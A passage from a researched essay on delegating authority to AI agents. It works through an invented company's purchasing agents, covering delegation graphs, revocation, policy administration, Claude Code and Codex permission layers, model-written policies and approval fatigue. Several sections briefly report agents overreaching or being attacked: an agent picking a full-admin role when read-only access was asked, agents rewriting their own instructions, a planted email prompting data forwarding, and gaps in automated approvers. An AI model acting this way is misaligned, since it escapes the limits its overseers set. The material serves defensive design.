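- Composition links join two units from separately governed areas. They carry an agreement on whether one side's consent is enough, which rules must survive and what each side keeps to itself.
- Precedence links settle which unit prevails in a particular kind of conflict. Finance could prevail on amounts, for example, while security prevails on the handling of data.
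- Overlap links mark places where two units cover the same decision. Designers do not draw these in advance. They find them by analysing the finished graph.

In the invented company, only the first kind has appeared so far. The company would need a composition link as soon as it let the supplier's agent take part in decisions, for instance by choosing a substitute when toner is out of stock. The agreement on that link would have to state whether the supplier may choose alone and up to what price.

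Sempf calls the design a blueprint, not code. It gives the company terms for discussing disagreements between departments, but somebody still has to turn "office supplies" into a scope that a program can evaluate.

### Delegation laid over existing permissions

*Overlaying Governance*, by Amjad Ibrahim and Yong Li of Huawei, starts from permissions that an organisation already has. The company's system may already record that Dana can order from the office-supplies account, and rewriting all such rules for agents would be wasteful. Relationship-based systems like Google's Zanzibar are an obvious foundation, but *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that they were designed for people and do not natively handle one agent acting for another. Ibrahim and Li add the missing relations as an overlay, using OpenFGA, an open-source relative of Zanzibar that allows conditions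 on links.

They distinguish six types of delegation:

| Type | What the delegate may do | Example in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | The agent may place any order Dana may place |
| Scoped | Only some actions, or use only some resources | Orders for paper and toner |
| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds | Orders from the company's own network |
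| Depth-bounded | Delegate further for at most *K* steps | With *K* = 1, the purchasing agent may use ordering agents, which may use nobody |
| Temporal | Act only within a set period | Orders until Friday evening |
| Group | Act only if several principals have agreed | Orders once Dana and the director have both consented |

The types can be combined, and temporal delegation is a special case of conditional delegation. Ibrahim and Li compare full delegation to classical impersonation, but they also require agents to have their own identities. A fully delegated purchasing agent would therefore have all of Dana's power over orders, but its own name would still appear in the log.

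The overlay also adds *sessions* and *scopes*. A session is one live run of an agent. A scope is an area of work, such as a project or a department (a narrower meaning than in "the scope of a grant"). Scopes can contain other scopes, so an agent with a session in the purchasing scope is also in scope for the office-supplies account inside it.

The central rule is that an agent gains access only if it belongs to two sets at once: the agents in scope for the resource, and the agents reachable by delegation from a human who has that access. For a permission *r* on a resource *o*, let *S*(*o*) be the agents in scope and *D*(*r*, *o*) the agents reachable from a human with permission *r*. The agents that may act are

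*S*(*o*) ∩ *D*(*r*, *o*).

If *H*(*r*, *o*) is everyone who had the permission before any agents arrived, the full list of principals with access is

*H*(*r*, *o*) ∪ (*S*(*o*) ∩ *D*(*r*, *o*)).

Suppose the accounts department's invoice agent is matching bills to orders in the purchasing scope. It is in *S* but not in *D*, because nobody with the right to order has delegated to it, so it cannot order anything. If Dana delegated to another agent last week but that agent has no session open, it is in *D* but not in *S* and cannot order either.

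### What the proofs establish

Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay does not change the permissions of any existing person or service, because it deletes nothing from the old rules and adds only a branch that contains agents.

They also prove soundness, meaning that an agent has a permission only if some human holds that permission under the original rules, a chain of currently valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a suitable scope. So if one of these conditions fails and no other human, chain or session can take its place, the agent's next request fails.

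Both results depend on assumptions about how the company sets up the overlay:

- The new names must not clash with names in the old system.
- Every chain must start from a human.
- That human must hold the permission under the original rules.
- Agents must be a new kind of principal, separate from every principal already in the old system.
- The definitions must not be circular.
- If agents inherit access from a folder to its contents, the old rules must let people inherit it in the same way.

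The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that agents are separate from older principals. Suppose the security engineer registered the purchasing agent last year as an ordinary user with its own right to order. The old rules would still let it order without a delegation, and deleting Dana's link would not stop it. A company that adopts the overlay should therefore first search its existing accounts for agents. The proofs also don't cover actions that bypass the enforcement points or delegations that someone recorded falsely.

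Soundness does not include attenuation, because a delegation link in the core rule does not name a permission. If Dana may read and edit the supplier register and delegates to an agent so that it can read, the rule follows the same link for both permissions, so the agent can also edit unless a condition on the link or a separate scope prevents it. Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to the policy designer and list its formal treatment as future work. They also leave depth limits and group consent out of the core rule, but describe ways to add both. The company can use the overlay to check whether a chain exists, but it still needs a test like Wei and Xiong's to check that each link is narrower than the one before.

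### May ordering agent A place a $1,500 order?

On Wednesday, ordering agent A tries to buy $1,500 worth of toner from an approved supplier. Under the company's existing rules, the director has already granted Dana the right to order from the office-supplies account, so the overlay's chains start with Dana.

Four agents have sessions in the purchasing scope:

*S* = {purchasing agent, agent A, agent B, invoice agent}.

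To find *D*, start at Dana and follow each link whose conditions hold for this order. In OpenFGA a link whose condition fails is treated as absent for that check. Dana's link to the purchasing agent holds, because $1,500 is below $2,000 and the month is not over. The link to agent A holds too, because $1,500 is below $1,600, the order is for toner and Friday has not come. The link to agent B fails on both the amount and the product. The result is

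*D* = {purchasing agent, agent A}

and

*S* ∩ *D* = {purchasing agent, agent A}.

Agent A is in the intersection, so it may place the order if the monthly limits allow it. So far this month, agent A has spent $3,800 and agent B has spent $2,200. The new order would bring agent A's spending to $5,300, under its $6,000 limit, and the agents' combined spending to $7,500, under the director's $10,000 limit, so the order may go through.

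The running totals need more care than the links. If agent A submits two such orders at the same moment, both checks may read the old total of $3,800 and approve the orders, bringing agent A's spending to $6,800. Wei and Xiong address this, as does *AOS*, by checking the total and reserving the money in a single step that no other order can interrupt.

### Removing a link

On Thursday Dana moves to another department and deletes her delegation to the purchasing agent. The sessions are still open, *S* is unchanged, and the purchasing agent's link to agent A is still on the map. But no path now leads to any agent from a human with the right to order, so *D* is empty, and so is *S* ∩ *D*. If agent A submits the same $1,500 order, the permission system refuses it.

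*VERA* (2026) gives a general formula for what a removal takes away. Let reach(*G*) be all the principals that the root can reach in the graph *G*, and *R* the removed links. The principals that lose authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*),

meaning those that the root could reach before and cannot reach now. Removing Dana's link takes authority from the purchasing agent and both ordering agents. If she had kept it and the purchasing agent had removed its own link to agent A, only agent A would have lost anything.

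The answer changes if there is a second path. Suppose Omar, the facilities manager, may also order from the account and has delegated to the same purchasing agent on the same terms. When Dana deletes her link, every agent remains reachable through Omar, so the formula gives an empty set. She may believe that she has stopped the purchases, but agent A can continue. This is consistent with the soundness proof, which guarantees only that the chain starts with some human who has the right, even if the agent is working for someone else. The formula in *VERA* also assumes that one valid path is enough, so rules that require two people's consent need a different calculation. Before deleting a link, the company should therefore compute what the deletion will take away and, if it will take away nothing, look for the other path.

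### Overlaps, gaps and long chains

Once the company has drawn its graph, it can look for faults that no single request would bring to light.

Omar's authority can overlap with Dana's. Suppose Dana's authority covers office supplies from approved suppliers, while Omar may furnish the meeting rooms from any shop, up to $1,000. A $700 whiteboard for a meeting room falls under both rules, but only Omar's permits buying it from a shop that is not on the approved list. Unless somebody has decided which rule governs, the outcome may depend on whether the agent asks Dana or Omar. Sempf proposes precedence for such cases, and a companion article, Sempf (2026), *The Arbitration Patterns*, sets out to design a way to decide between two governed agents that disagree.

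Gaps are actions that somebody can perform but nobody has authorised. To find them, the company lists every operation that its agents' tools allow and looks for a chain from the root to each. For example, the purchasing agent's write access to the supplier register lets it change bank details, but no link in the graph authorises that change. Such a gap causes delay and a few complaints if the system refuses operations that no link permits, but it makes fraud possible if the tool works for anyone who has access to it. The company can appoint an owner for the operation or remove it from the agent's tools.

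Long chains are easy to see on the map but harder to judge. If agent A could commission a price-comparison agent, which could commission a web-search agent, the web-search agent would be four links from Dana, who chose only the purchasing agent. Attenuation ensures that the web-search agent holds no more authority than Dana gave, but it doesn't ensure that any of the later choices was sensible. Software can trace the chain easily, since the method in *SentinelAgent* takes a number of steps proportional to the chain's length. It is harder for the person who has to explain a bad purchase to the director, because they must account for the decision at each link. The limits on further delegation in the table prevent such long chains by ending every chain at the ordering agents.

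An authority graph contains only recorded grants, so it would have shown no link between Clinton's emergency agent and the agent that wrote the repair for it.

### Whether earlier models could do this

The older literature contradicts all three of Sempf's claims about what the authority graph adds. Sempf acknowledges that the graph draws on roles, attributes and capabilities, but claims that no existing access control model treats composition across separately governed domains as a main concern, that none operates across such domains, and that "No existing model diagnoses."

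Work across domains goes back at least to 1994, when Gong and Qian's *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* represented separately run systems as directed graphs and joined them with new links. In their example, a corporation buys a research organisation in which Alice, a supervisor, may read Bob's files but Bob may not read hers. At the corporation, Diana may read the files of Charles, a vice president. After the purchase, Charles gains access to Alice's files. If Bob then gains access to Diana's files, he can reach Alice's through Diana and Charles, which breaks the research organisation's rule even though each new link looks harmless on its own.

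Gong and Qian require that joining systems neither removes access that one of them allowed internally nor creates access that it refused. Their algorithm detects violations by computing every path in the joined graph and comparing them with the paths inside each original system. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of entities.

*A Modular Approach to Composing Access Control Policies* (Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati, 2000) defines an algebra for combining policies written by independent authorities. Addition permits whatever either policy permits, conjunction permits only what both permit, and overriding replaces part of one policy with the matching part of another. In the whiteboard example, adding Dana's and Omar's rules would allow the purchase, while conjunction would refuse it. The algebra can also include a policy whose contents are unknown, as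 long as its owner answers yes or no to each request. That would suit a supplier that does not want to show its rules to customers.

Several papers address how to diagnose problems in policies. *On attribute-based usage control policy ratification for cooperative computing context* (2013) lists coverage and conflict among the usual tasks of policy analysis. *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming* (2015) presents a tool that finds gaps, contradictions and unreachable rules in policies written in XACML, a standard policy language. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) defines checks for whether a policy applies to every request and whether two policies ever apply to the same one. These checks correspond closely to Sempf's gaps and overlaps. *A Formal Framework for Policy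 Analysis*, by Craven, Lobo and colleagues, extends logical analysis to obligations as well as permissions.

Sempf could reply that several of these are tools for analysing a model, not models themselves. That may justify the sentence about diagnosis on a strict reading, but it does not address the work of Gong and Qian or Bonatti and colleagues. A more modest claim would be easier to defend. Gong and Qian's systems are static and contain only read and write access, with no spending limits, expiry dates or agents that delegate while they work. Sempf combines delegation, composition, precedence and diagnosis in one scheme and applies them to decisions instead of files, which is useful to a designer even though most of the parts are old.

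Gong and Qian also show that, when the company connects its graph to the supplier's, it can quickly check whether a proposed set of links is safe. If the set is unsafe, finding its largest safe subset is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A quick way to reach an acceptable answer is to add the links one at a time and leave out any that causes a violation. A link added early can block two useful ones later, so the company should start with the links it needs most.

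## Deciding who may write and change policy

In the invented company, Dana may spend money but may not raise the director's limits, while the security engineer can raise those limits in the permission system but may not spend. A company that records the right to spend and the right to raise limits in the same way may end up giving both to one principal.

### Using authority and administering it

*Administrative authority* is authority over policies and grants, such as the right to set a limit, remove a link or decide who may delegate. The links from Dana to her agents only let them place orders. If the purchasing agent also had administrative authority, it could raise its limit to $5,000, buy the printer and restore the old limit a minute later. The payment service would detect no violation, because the order complied with the policy in force when it arrived.

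The company also has to control administrative acts that don't look like policy changes, such as marking a supplier as approved or resetting the month's spending count. Acts that only narrow a grant are less of a concern, because they give an agent nothing that the director had not already allowed.

### Earlier models of administration

Access control researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents. ARBAC97, which Ravi Sandhu and colleagues published in 1999, separates administrative roles from ordinary ones and limits each administrator to part of the organisation. Its basic rule, can_assign(*a*, *c*, *R*), lets a holder of administrative role *a* give any role in the range *R* to a user who meets condition *c*. In the invented company, an office manager might be allowed to make trained employees "purchasers" but not "approvers". The model limits each step an administrator takes,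 but several permitted steps by different administrators can still give someone a role that nobody intended them to have, and no known method always finds such sequences quickly.

The administration and delegation profile of XACML, the policy language, adds a check on who wrote a policy. A policy can name its issuer. Before applying such a policy, the software looks for another policy that allowed the issuer to write it. It repeats this check on each policy it finds until it reaches one with no issuer, which it treats as trusted. If it can't trace the policy back this way, it disregards it. A rule written by Dana would count only if the director's policy let her write rules of that kind.

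Cloud platforms offer a simpler device. On Amazon Web Services, an administrator can attach a *permission boundary* to an account, which caps what the account's own policies can grant. If *P* is what those policies allow and *B* is the boundary, the account gets only

*P* ∩ *B*.

With the boundary, a central team can let developers write policies for new accounts without reading each policy, as long as the developers must attach the boundary and cannot edit or remove it. The boundary does not grant any permissions by itself.

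### Who should hold administrative authority

One option is for a central office to write all the policy. Everyone knows whom to ask, and two departments cannot issue contradictory rules. But the office has to foresee how every agent will work. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that hand-written rules are too strict in some contexts and too loose in others, because their writers cannot account for every one. If Dana has to wait a week for an answer, she may connect an agent without telling anyone, as Clinton warned. A stolen administrator account would also put every agent in the company at risk.

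The company can instead set policy in layers, where each level may only narrow the one above. The director sets a $2,000 spending limit, the purchasing team may lower it to $1,000, and Dana may lower it again. People close to the work can adjust the rules without a meeting, and their mistakes can block purchases but cannot allow spending above the director's limit. Layers work badly when the top level is wrong. If the director's limit is too low, nobody below can raise it, and if it is too high, the lower levels may have little reason to tighten it.

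Business, security and legal staff can also share ownership, since each knows something the others don't. In *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, Subbarayalu describes an insurer's agent that wrongly confirmed in writing that a customer's policy included protection against a 5% loss. Nobody noticed for three weeks. The agent had access to the product information, but nobody had decided what it was allowed to confirm to a customer. A lawyer would probably have raised that question, because a written confirmation can bind the company. Subbarayalu, a consultant at PwC, recommends a business owner and a technical owner for each agent. Senior leaders would decide which actions remain with people, how much risk to accept, and when to suspend an agent. The article offers cases and advice but doesn't compare this arrangement with others. When ownership is shared, each owner may assume that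 another has checked a rule, or each may have a veto and nothing gets decided.

Layers suit the invented company's spending limits. Shared ownership works best if each subject has one owner: the director would decide amounts, the engineer would decide which credentials agents may use, and a lawyer would decide which contract terms they may accept.

### What coding agents let each party change

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both use such layers. A company can deploy settings to its employees' machines, employees have their own settings, and a software project can contain a settings file that everyone working on it receives. The table draws on Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* and related documentation from both companies.

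| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator can lock | Permission rules, the choice of models, and the mode that skips permission prompts | Sandbox modes, approval policy, web search, and connections to outside tools |
| A user can change | Any setting the administrator has not fixed | Any setting the requirements leave open, including the company's defaults, which return at the next start |
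| A project file can | Forbid actions at once, but allow them only after the user trusts the folder | Change settings only after the user trusts the project |
| In a conflict | The highest level prevails for single values, while most lists merge | The administrator's requirements prevail, and the strictest command rule applies |

In Claude Code, a company's managed settings rank highest, followed by options typed at the start of a session, the user's private settings for the project, the project's shared file, and the user's general settings. Permission rules don't follow this ranking. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that requires asking first, which overrides one that allows the action, however specific each rule is, so the company's prohibitions always hold. But lists of allowed actions from all levels merge, so a user or a trusted project can allow something the company never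 considered, unless the administrator turns on a setting that makes only the company's permission rules apply. Codex comes closer in one respect to a system where rules can only restrict, because a command rule in the administrator's requirements may forbid a command or require a prompt but may not allow a command.

Users can also write policy without opening a settings file. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a standing rule for that project. In one version of the product, the user can save the rule to the project's shared file, where it applies to everyone working on the project. Users who choose "don't ask again" are exercising administrative authority, even though they appear to be approving a single command.

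The documentation also shows how shared ownership of policy can cause problems. If several teams write parts of a company's Claude Code policy, each can put its part in a separate file, and the program reads the files in alphabetical order. When two files set different values for the same option, the later one usually prevails, so file names could decide a conflict between the finance and security teams' settings. If two teams deliver policy by different routes, such as a web console and device management software, Claude Code by default applies the higher-ranked source and ignores most of the other without a warning. An administrator can have it merge them instead, and a status command lists the sources it skipped.

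Both systems depend on the machine they run on. A developer with administrator rights can edit the company's settings file, and Anthropic notes that its managed settings do not apply to other tools. If Codex has no valid saved copy of the requirements from OpenAI's cloud service and a network fault prevents it from fetching them, it continues without that layer of policy. This keeps employees working, but a payment service that cannot read a spending limit should refuse the order.

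### Agents that can edit their own instructions

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) gives a rule for all autonomous AI systems: "The agent operates within the policy; it does not author it." People who can answer for the outcome should decide in advance which actions are reversible, which need review first, and which no agent may take. They should record these decisions as policy and revisit them when conditions change. Dykstra adds that an agent proposing a change should not control the approval policy or logging settings that accountability for the change depends on.

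The rule is harder to apply when an agent can edit files that shape its own behaviour. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instructions, which contained much of their guidance on whom to obey, so editing them was in effect writing policy. Claude Code separates instructions from permission rules. Its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, affects what the model tries to do, but Anthropic states that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. An agent that adds "orders up to $5,000 are fine" to its notes may try more expensive orders, but the edit doesn't change what an enforcement point will allow.

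The settings that the program does enforce need stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default sandbox lets it write to its workspace but makes the configuration folder there read-only. Claude Code has special rules for writes to its configuration folder, and a user's standing permission to edit files there does not count as approval. Anthropic exempts certain memory files so the agent can keep notes that influence later sessions. In some modes, a second model decides whether to allow a write to the configuration. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the agent can make such writes without asking. Neither type of mode satisfies Dykstra's rule by itself. A company can still satisfy it by keeping the limits that matter in managed settings, on a machine where the agent has no administrator rights.

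### Rules written by a model

A model can also write the policy before the agent starts work. In Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian propose, a language model receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and information the developer has marked as trusted. It writes a rule for each tool and a reason for each rule. Ordinary code then checks the agent's actions against the rules. If Alice asks for replies to urgent work emails, the policy lets the agent send messages from her account to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject, but it does not let the agent delete anything. Because the policy-writing model never reads incoming mail, an attacker cannot alter the rules by sending a message.

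In a small test with 20 office tasks, an agent completed an average of 12 with Conseca, 14 with no policy, and none with a fixed policy that blocked every change. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward security reports. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the task did not call for it, while Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

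*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantees assume a safe policy-writing model, and that a hijacked agent could combine several permitted actions into a harmful sequence. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor whose team includes both of Conseca's authors, addresses part of the second problem with policies that take account of what has already happened. If a user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the agent must first read the transactions and may then pay only a sender and an amount listed there. Even when an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks. The agent's success rate stayed within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's.

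Tiffany and colleagues suggest that models can now write such policies without people writing or auditing them. That may be reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user can decide what it should do, but it doesn't work for Dana, who is spending someone else's money. If she asks for a $2,400 repair, a policy that faithfully reflects her request will allow the repair even though it exceeds the director's limit. Sapien is designed to accept the user's request as given, and a vague request produces a broad policy. The company therefore needs something like a permission boundary, so that an action must satisfy both the policy written for Dana's task and the director's policy.

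With that boundary in place, a rule that a model writes for a single task can only narrow what the director has allowed, so nobody has to approve each one. The policy-writing system still needs an owner, because whoever chooses its model, its instructions and the information it may trust affects every policy it produces. Sapien can also leave part of a policy open until the agent has read a source the user named, such as a to-do list, so anyone who can add to the list has some influence over the rules.

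The person who owns a limit must approve any rule that widens existing policy. For the $2,400 repair, that person is the director, not Dana. Progent is another system in which a model writes the policy. Tiffany and colleagues report that the model revises the rules after every tool call, using the results. Those results may contain an attacker's text, but Zhou and Zhang report that Progent also requires approval for any expansion of the policy, so the protection depends on who gives that approval.

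Whoever approves a rule must read the part that the software enforces. In Conseca's email example, the stated reason limits recipients to people on a list of work contacts, but the rule itself accepts any address at the company's domain. A person who read only the reason would think the policy was narrower than it is. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reason matches the rule, and make user approval optional.

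### A template for the policy

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, offer a template for the document that people would ratify. Before using it, a team has to show that it needs an agent at all. Dana might find that a fixed monthly order for paper is enough. If the team does need an agent, it fills in an Agentic Delegation Policy with six parts:

- Purpose states the goal, what counts as success, and when the agent must stop.
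- Authority sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take.
- Information and memory names the trusted sources and says what the agent may remember, and for how long.
- Coordination says when the agent must ask a question, hand over the work or call a person.
- Assurance lists the monitoring, logs and tests.
- Evolution says what the team must retest when the model, tools or rules change.

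In the paper's main example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges may read a patient's chart on its own and draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but may never sign a discharge order. It must stop if chart data have been missing for two hours. After a model upgrade, the hospital must retest the boundaries between these three levels of authority as well as the agent's accuracy.

The authority part of the template has no column for who may move an action between levels, because Arora and colleagues leave accountability to the organisation. The version below, for the purchasing agent, adds one.

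| Level | The purchasing agent's actions | Who may change the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Compare prices; order office supplies from approved suppliers through the ordering agents, up to $2,000 per order and $10,000 a month | The director; Dana may only narrow it |
| Advisory | Propose an order above $2,000; propose a new supplier | The director |
| Prohibited | Change a supplier's bank details, its own limits or the record of spending; approve its own proposals | The director and the engineer together |

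"Prohibited" means that no instruction to the agent can permit the action. If Dana tells the agent to update a bank account, it must refuse, and the permission system must block the change if it tries anyway. The director and the engineer can still amend the policy, but they must do so openly.

The template is easy to fill in, which is an advantage for a small company, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents harm. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through two examples, and they say the next step is to test it on real systems.

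### Who authorises the authoriser

The last column of the table also raises the question of who gave the director the right to set the limits. The chief executive may have done so, and the board may have given the chief executive that power. Each answer raises the same question about whoever granted the authority.

Inside a company, the chain of authority normally stops at the board. Delaware's corporation law, for example, places a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the law or the company's founding document provides otherwise. The invented company can therefore treat a board resolution on spending powers as the root of its authority graph. The board's power comes from legislation, and the legislature's from a constitution. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system finally rests on a "rule of recognition", which exists because officials accept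 and use it, with no further rule to authorise it. That shared practice is a secure enough basis for routine company purchases.

The chain of delegation cannot start with the purchasing agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Dykstra reaches a similar conclusion for security, arguing that when agents delegate to other agents, the chain must lead back to a human and the record must show what that person authorised and under what conditions. If the company leads a supplier reasonably to believe that someone may place large orders on its behalf, it may also be legally required to honour an order that breaks an internal limit the supplier didn't know about. It is less clear how courts will apply this doctrine to orders from AI agents.

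In software, the chain of authority ends instead with whoever can administer the permission system. An engineer may be able to change every spending limit with a password, even if the board gave the engineer no power over spending. The company can require both a director's confirmation and the engineer's action before a new limit takes effect. If the engineer can also switch off that requirement, the director should at least receive notice of every change through a channel the engineer does not control.

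## Granting an agent more permission than it started with

The $2,400 repair needs an elevation above the $2,000 limit, approved by the director or somebody the director has appointed. If each such request raises the limit and nobody lowers it again, the agents will end the year with more authority than anyone decided to give them. A procedure that avoids this has five steps:

1. The agent looks for another plan that fits its present grant.
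2. If it finds none, it states the smallest enlargement that would let it finish the task.
3. The permission system sends the request to someone entitled to approve it.
4. The approval covers one operation and has a time limit.
5. Once the agent has carried out the operation, or the time runs out, the enlargement lapses without anyone having to cancel it.

### Choosing a plan before asking for permission

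Engineers usually apply least privilege after a plan has been chosen, by granting only the permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should start with the choice of plan. In their example of the company report, the plan that uses a hosted service may need every permission on its list, so none can be removed, but local processing would disclose less. An approver who sees only the hosted plan will mistake its requirements for those of the task.

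They express the search as a formula. Let Π_*q*(*g*) be the plans that achieve goal *g* with at least quality *q*, let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and let *G* be the permissions in the current grant. The agent looks for

π ∈ Π_*q*(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

If several plans qualify, the agent compares how much access and disclosure each involves, what it costs and how much effort it requires from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can propose a limited increase in its permissions, offer a lesser result or ask for clarification.

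An agent with a low quality threshold *q* will rarely ask for anything and may deliver poor work. If the threshold is high, the agent can justify almost any request. The person who wants the goods should therefore set the threshold for expensive purchases.

Sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive, for example when one needs sensitive files on the company's own machines and another sends less sensitive files to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the approver both. They also propose authorising exploration separately from action, since an agent may have to look around before it knows what plans exist. The purchasing agent could be allowed to collect quotations for anything, at any price, but not to accept them.

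Agents don't reliably ask for the smallest increase in permission that a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the change.

### Settling a detail and enlarging a grant

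An agent often needs information that its grant leaves out. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent is permitted to send a summary to the contact at a partner organisation. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, which fills in a missing detail without expanding the grant. The agent then retrieves a document containing a request to copy Bob as well. Even if the request looks sensible, Bob would be a new recipient, so the agent needs approval from someone with authority to add him.

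The agent therefore needs to know which decisions a source is allowed to make, as well as whether the source is trusted. The directory may be completely accurate and still have no authority to add recipients. Restricting the form of an answer doesn't remove this need. If the agent asks whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no", a "yes" from a source without authority to approve it can still lead the agent to send confidential data outside the company. A grant can give a source authority in advance, for instance by letting the agent follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions.

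Automated approvers also misjudge what a user has consented to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines dangerous actions that the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode had allowed. In most of them, the model recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

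### Who may approve

The user is the quickest person to ask and knows what the task is for, but cannot grant authority they do not hold. Users also approve actions they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants had to approve or block every action of a simulated assistant, and they blocked only 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Eleven of them let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. In another group, a model screened the actions first and referred all the excessive ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

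The owner of the resource is entitled to decide and can see competing claims on it. The director knows what else the company has to pay for this month, but may not know how urgent the repair is and may take a day to answer.

Several people can also approve jointly, which protects the company against one careless or dishonest approver. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of an institution that lets a person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both in the same workflow. Joint approval is slow, and each approver may assume that the others have checked the details. It suits rare changes that are hard to reverse, such as a new bank account for a supplier.

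An automated classifier answers a permission request within seconds, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. However, it can assess only the information its designers give it, and the company still has to decide how much permission it may grant.

No agent should approve its own request for more permission. If it could, it would have whatever authority it asked for. Any mistake or planted instruction that led to the request would also affect the agent's judgment of it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that lets a coding agent run a command, shows it which files changed and leaves it to undo any damage. In 102 tasks that involved a tool with hidden harmful behaviour, the agent undid changes in 66. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

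An automated approver needs its own place in the authority graph, outside the chain that runs from Dana to her agents. The director would grant it the right to approve requests up to, say, $2,500, and would handle larger ones herself or himself. The purchasing agent must not be able to configure or replace the approver. It also cannot appoint one of its sub-agents as approver, because it has no right to raise limits and attenuation prevents it from passing on a right it lacks. The approver should not be able to place orders, because it could then approve its own.

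Claude Code meets some of these conditions. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. But when an agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked the job up or guessed. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot turn on auto mode, so the material the agent is working on cannot change who approves its actions.

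### What happens when people approve all day

By August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier figures. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

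Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users turn it on more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some have probably replaced approval with another kind of supervision.

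Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for a product change. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue.

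Independent studies also found weaknesses in how people review agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents and found rising approval and declining scrutiny. Better code could explain the rise in approvals, but it would not make less scrutiny safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files.

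Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be tired of being asked. A system that learned from Dana's approvals could give an agent standing permission to do things she approved only out of fatigue.

The obvious remedy is to ask the user less often and about larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Zhou and Zhang would let one approval cover several operations that carry out the same decision, as long as its conditions still hold. This saves effort only if the conditions are precise, since an approval to "buy what the office needs" would cover almost anything.

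### How often automated approvers are wrong

Auto mode's error rate depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the hardest one, 128 system administration prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the targets, the possible damage or the risk was not.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions it allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
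| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the reviewer (Anthropic) | 7% |
| The dangerous commands from the experiment with testers (Anthropic) | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

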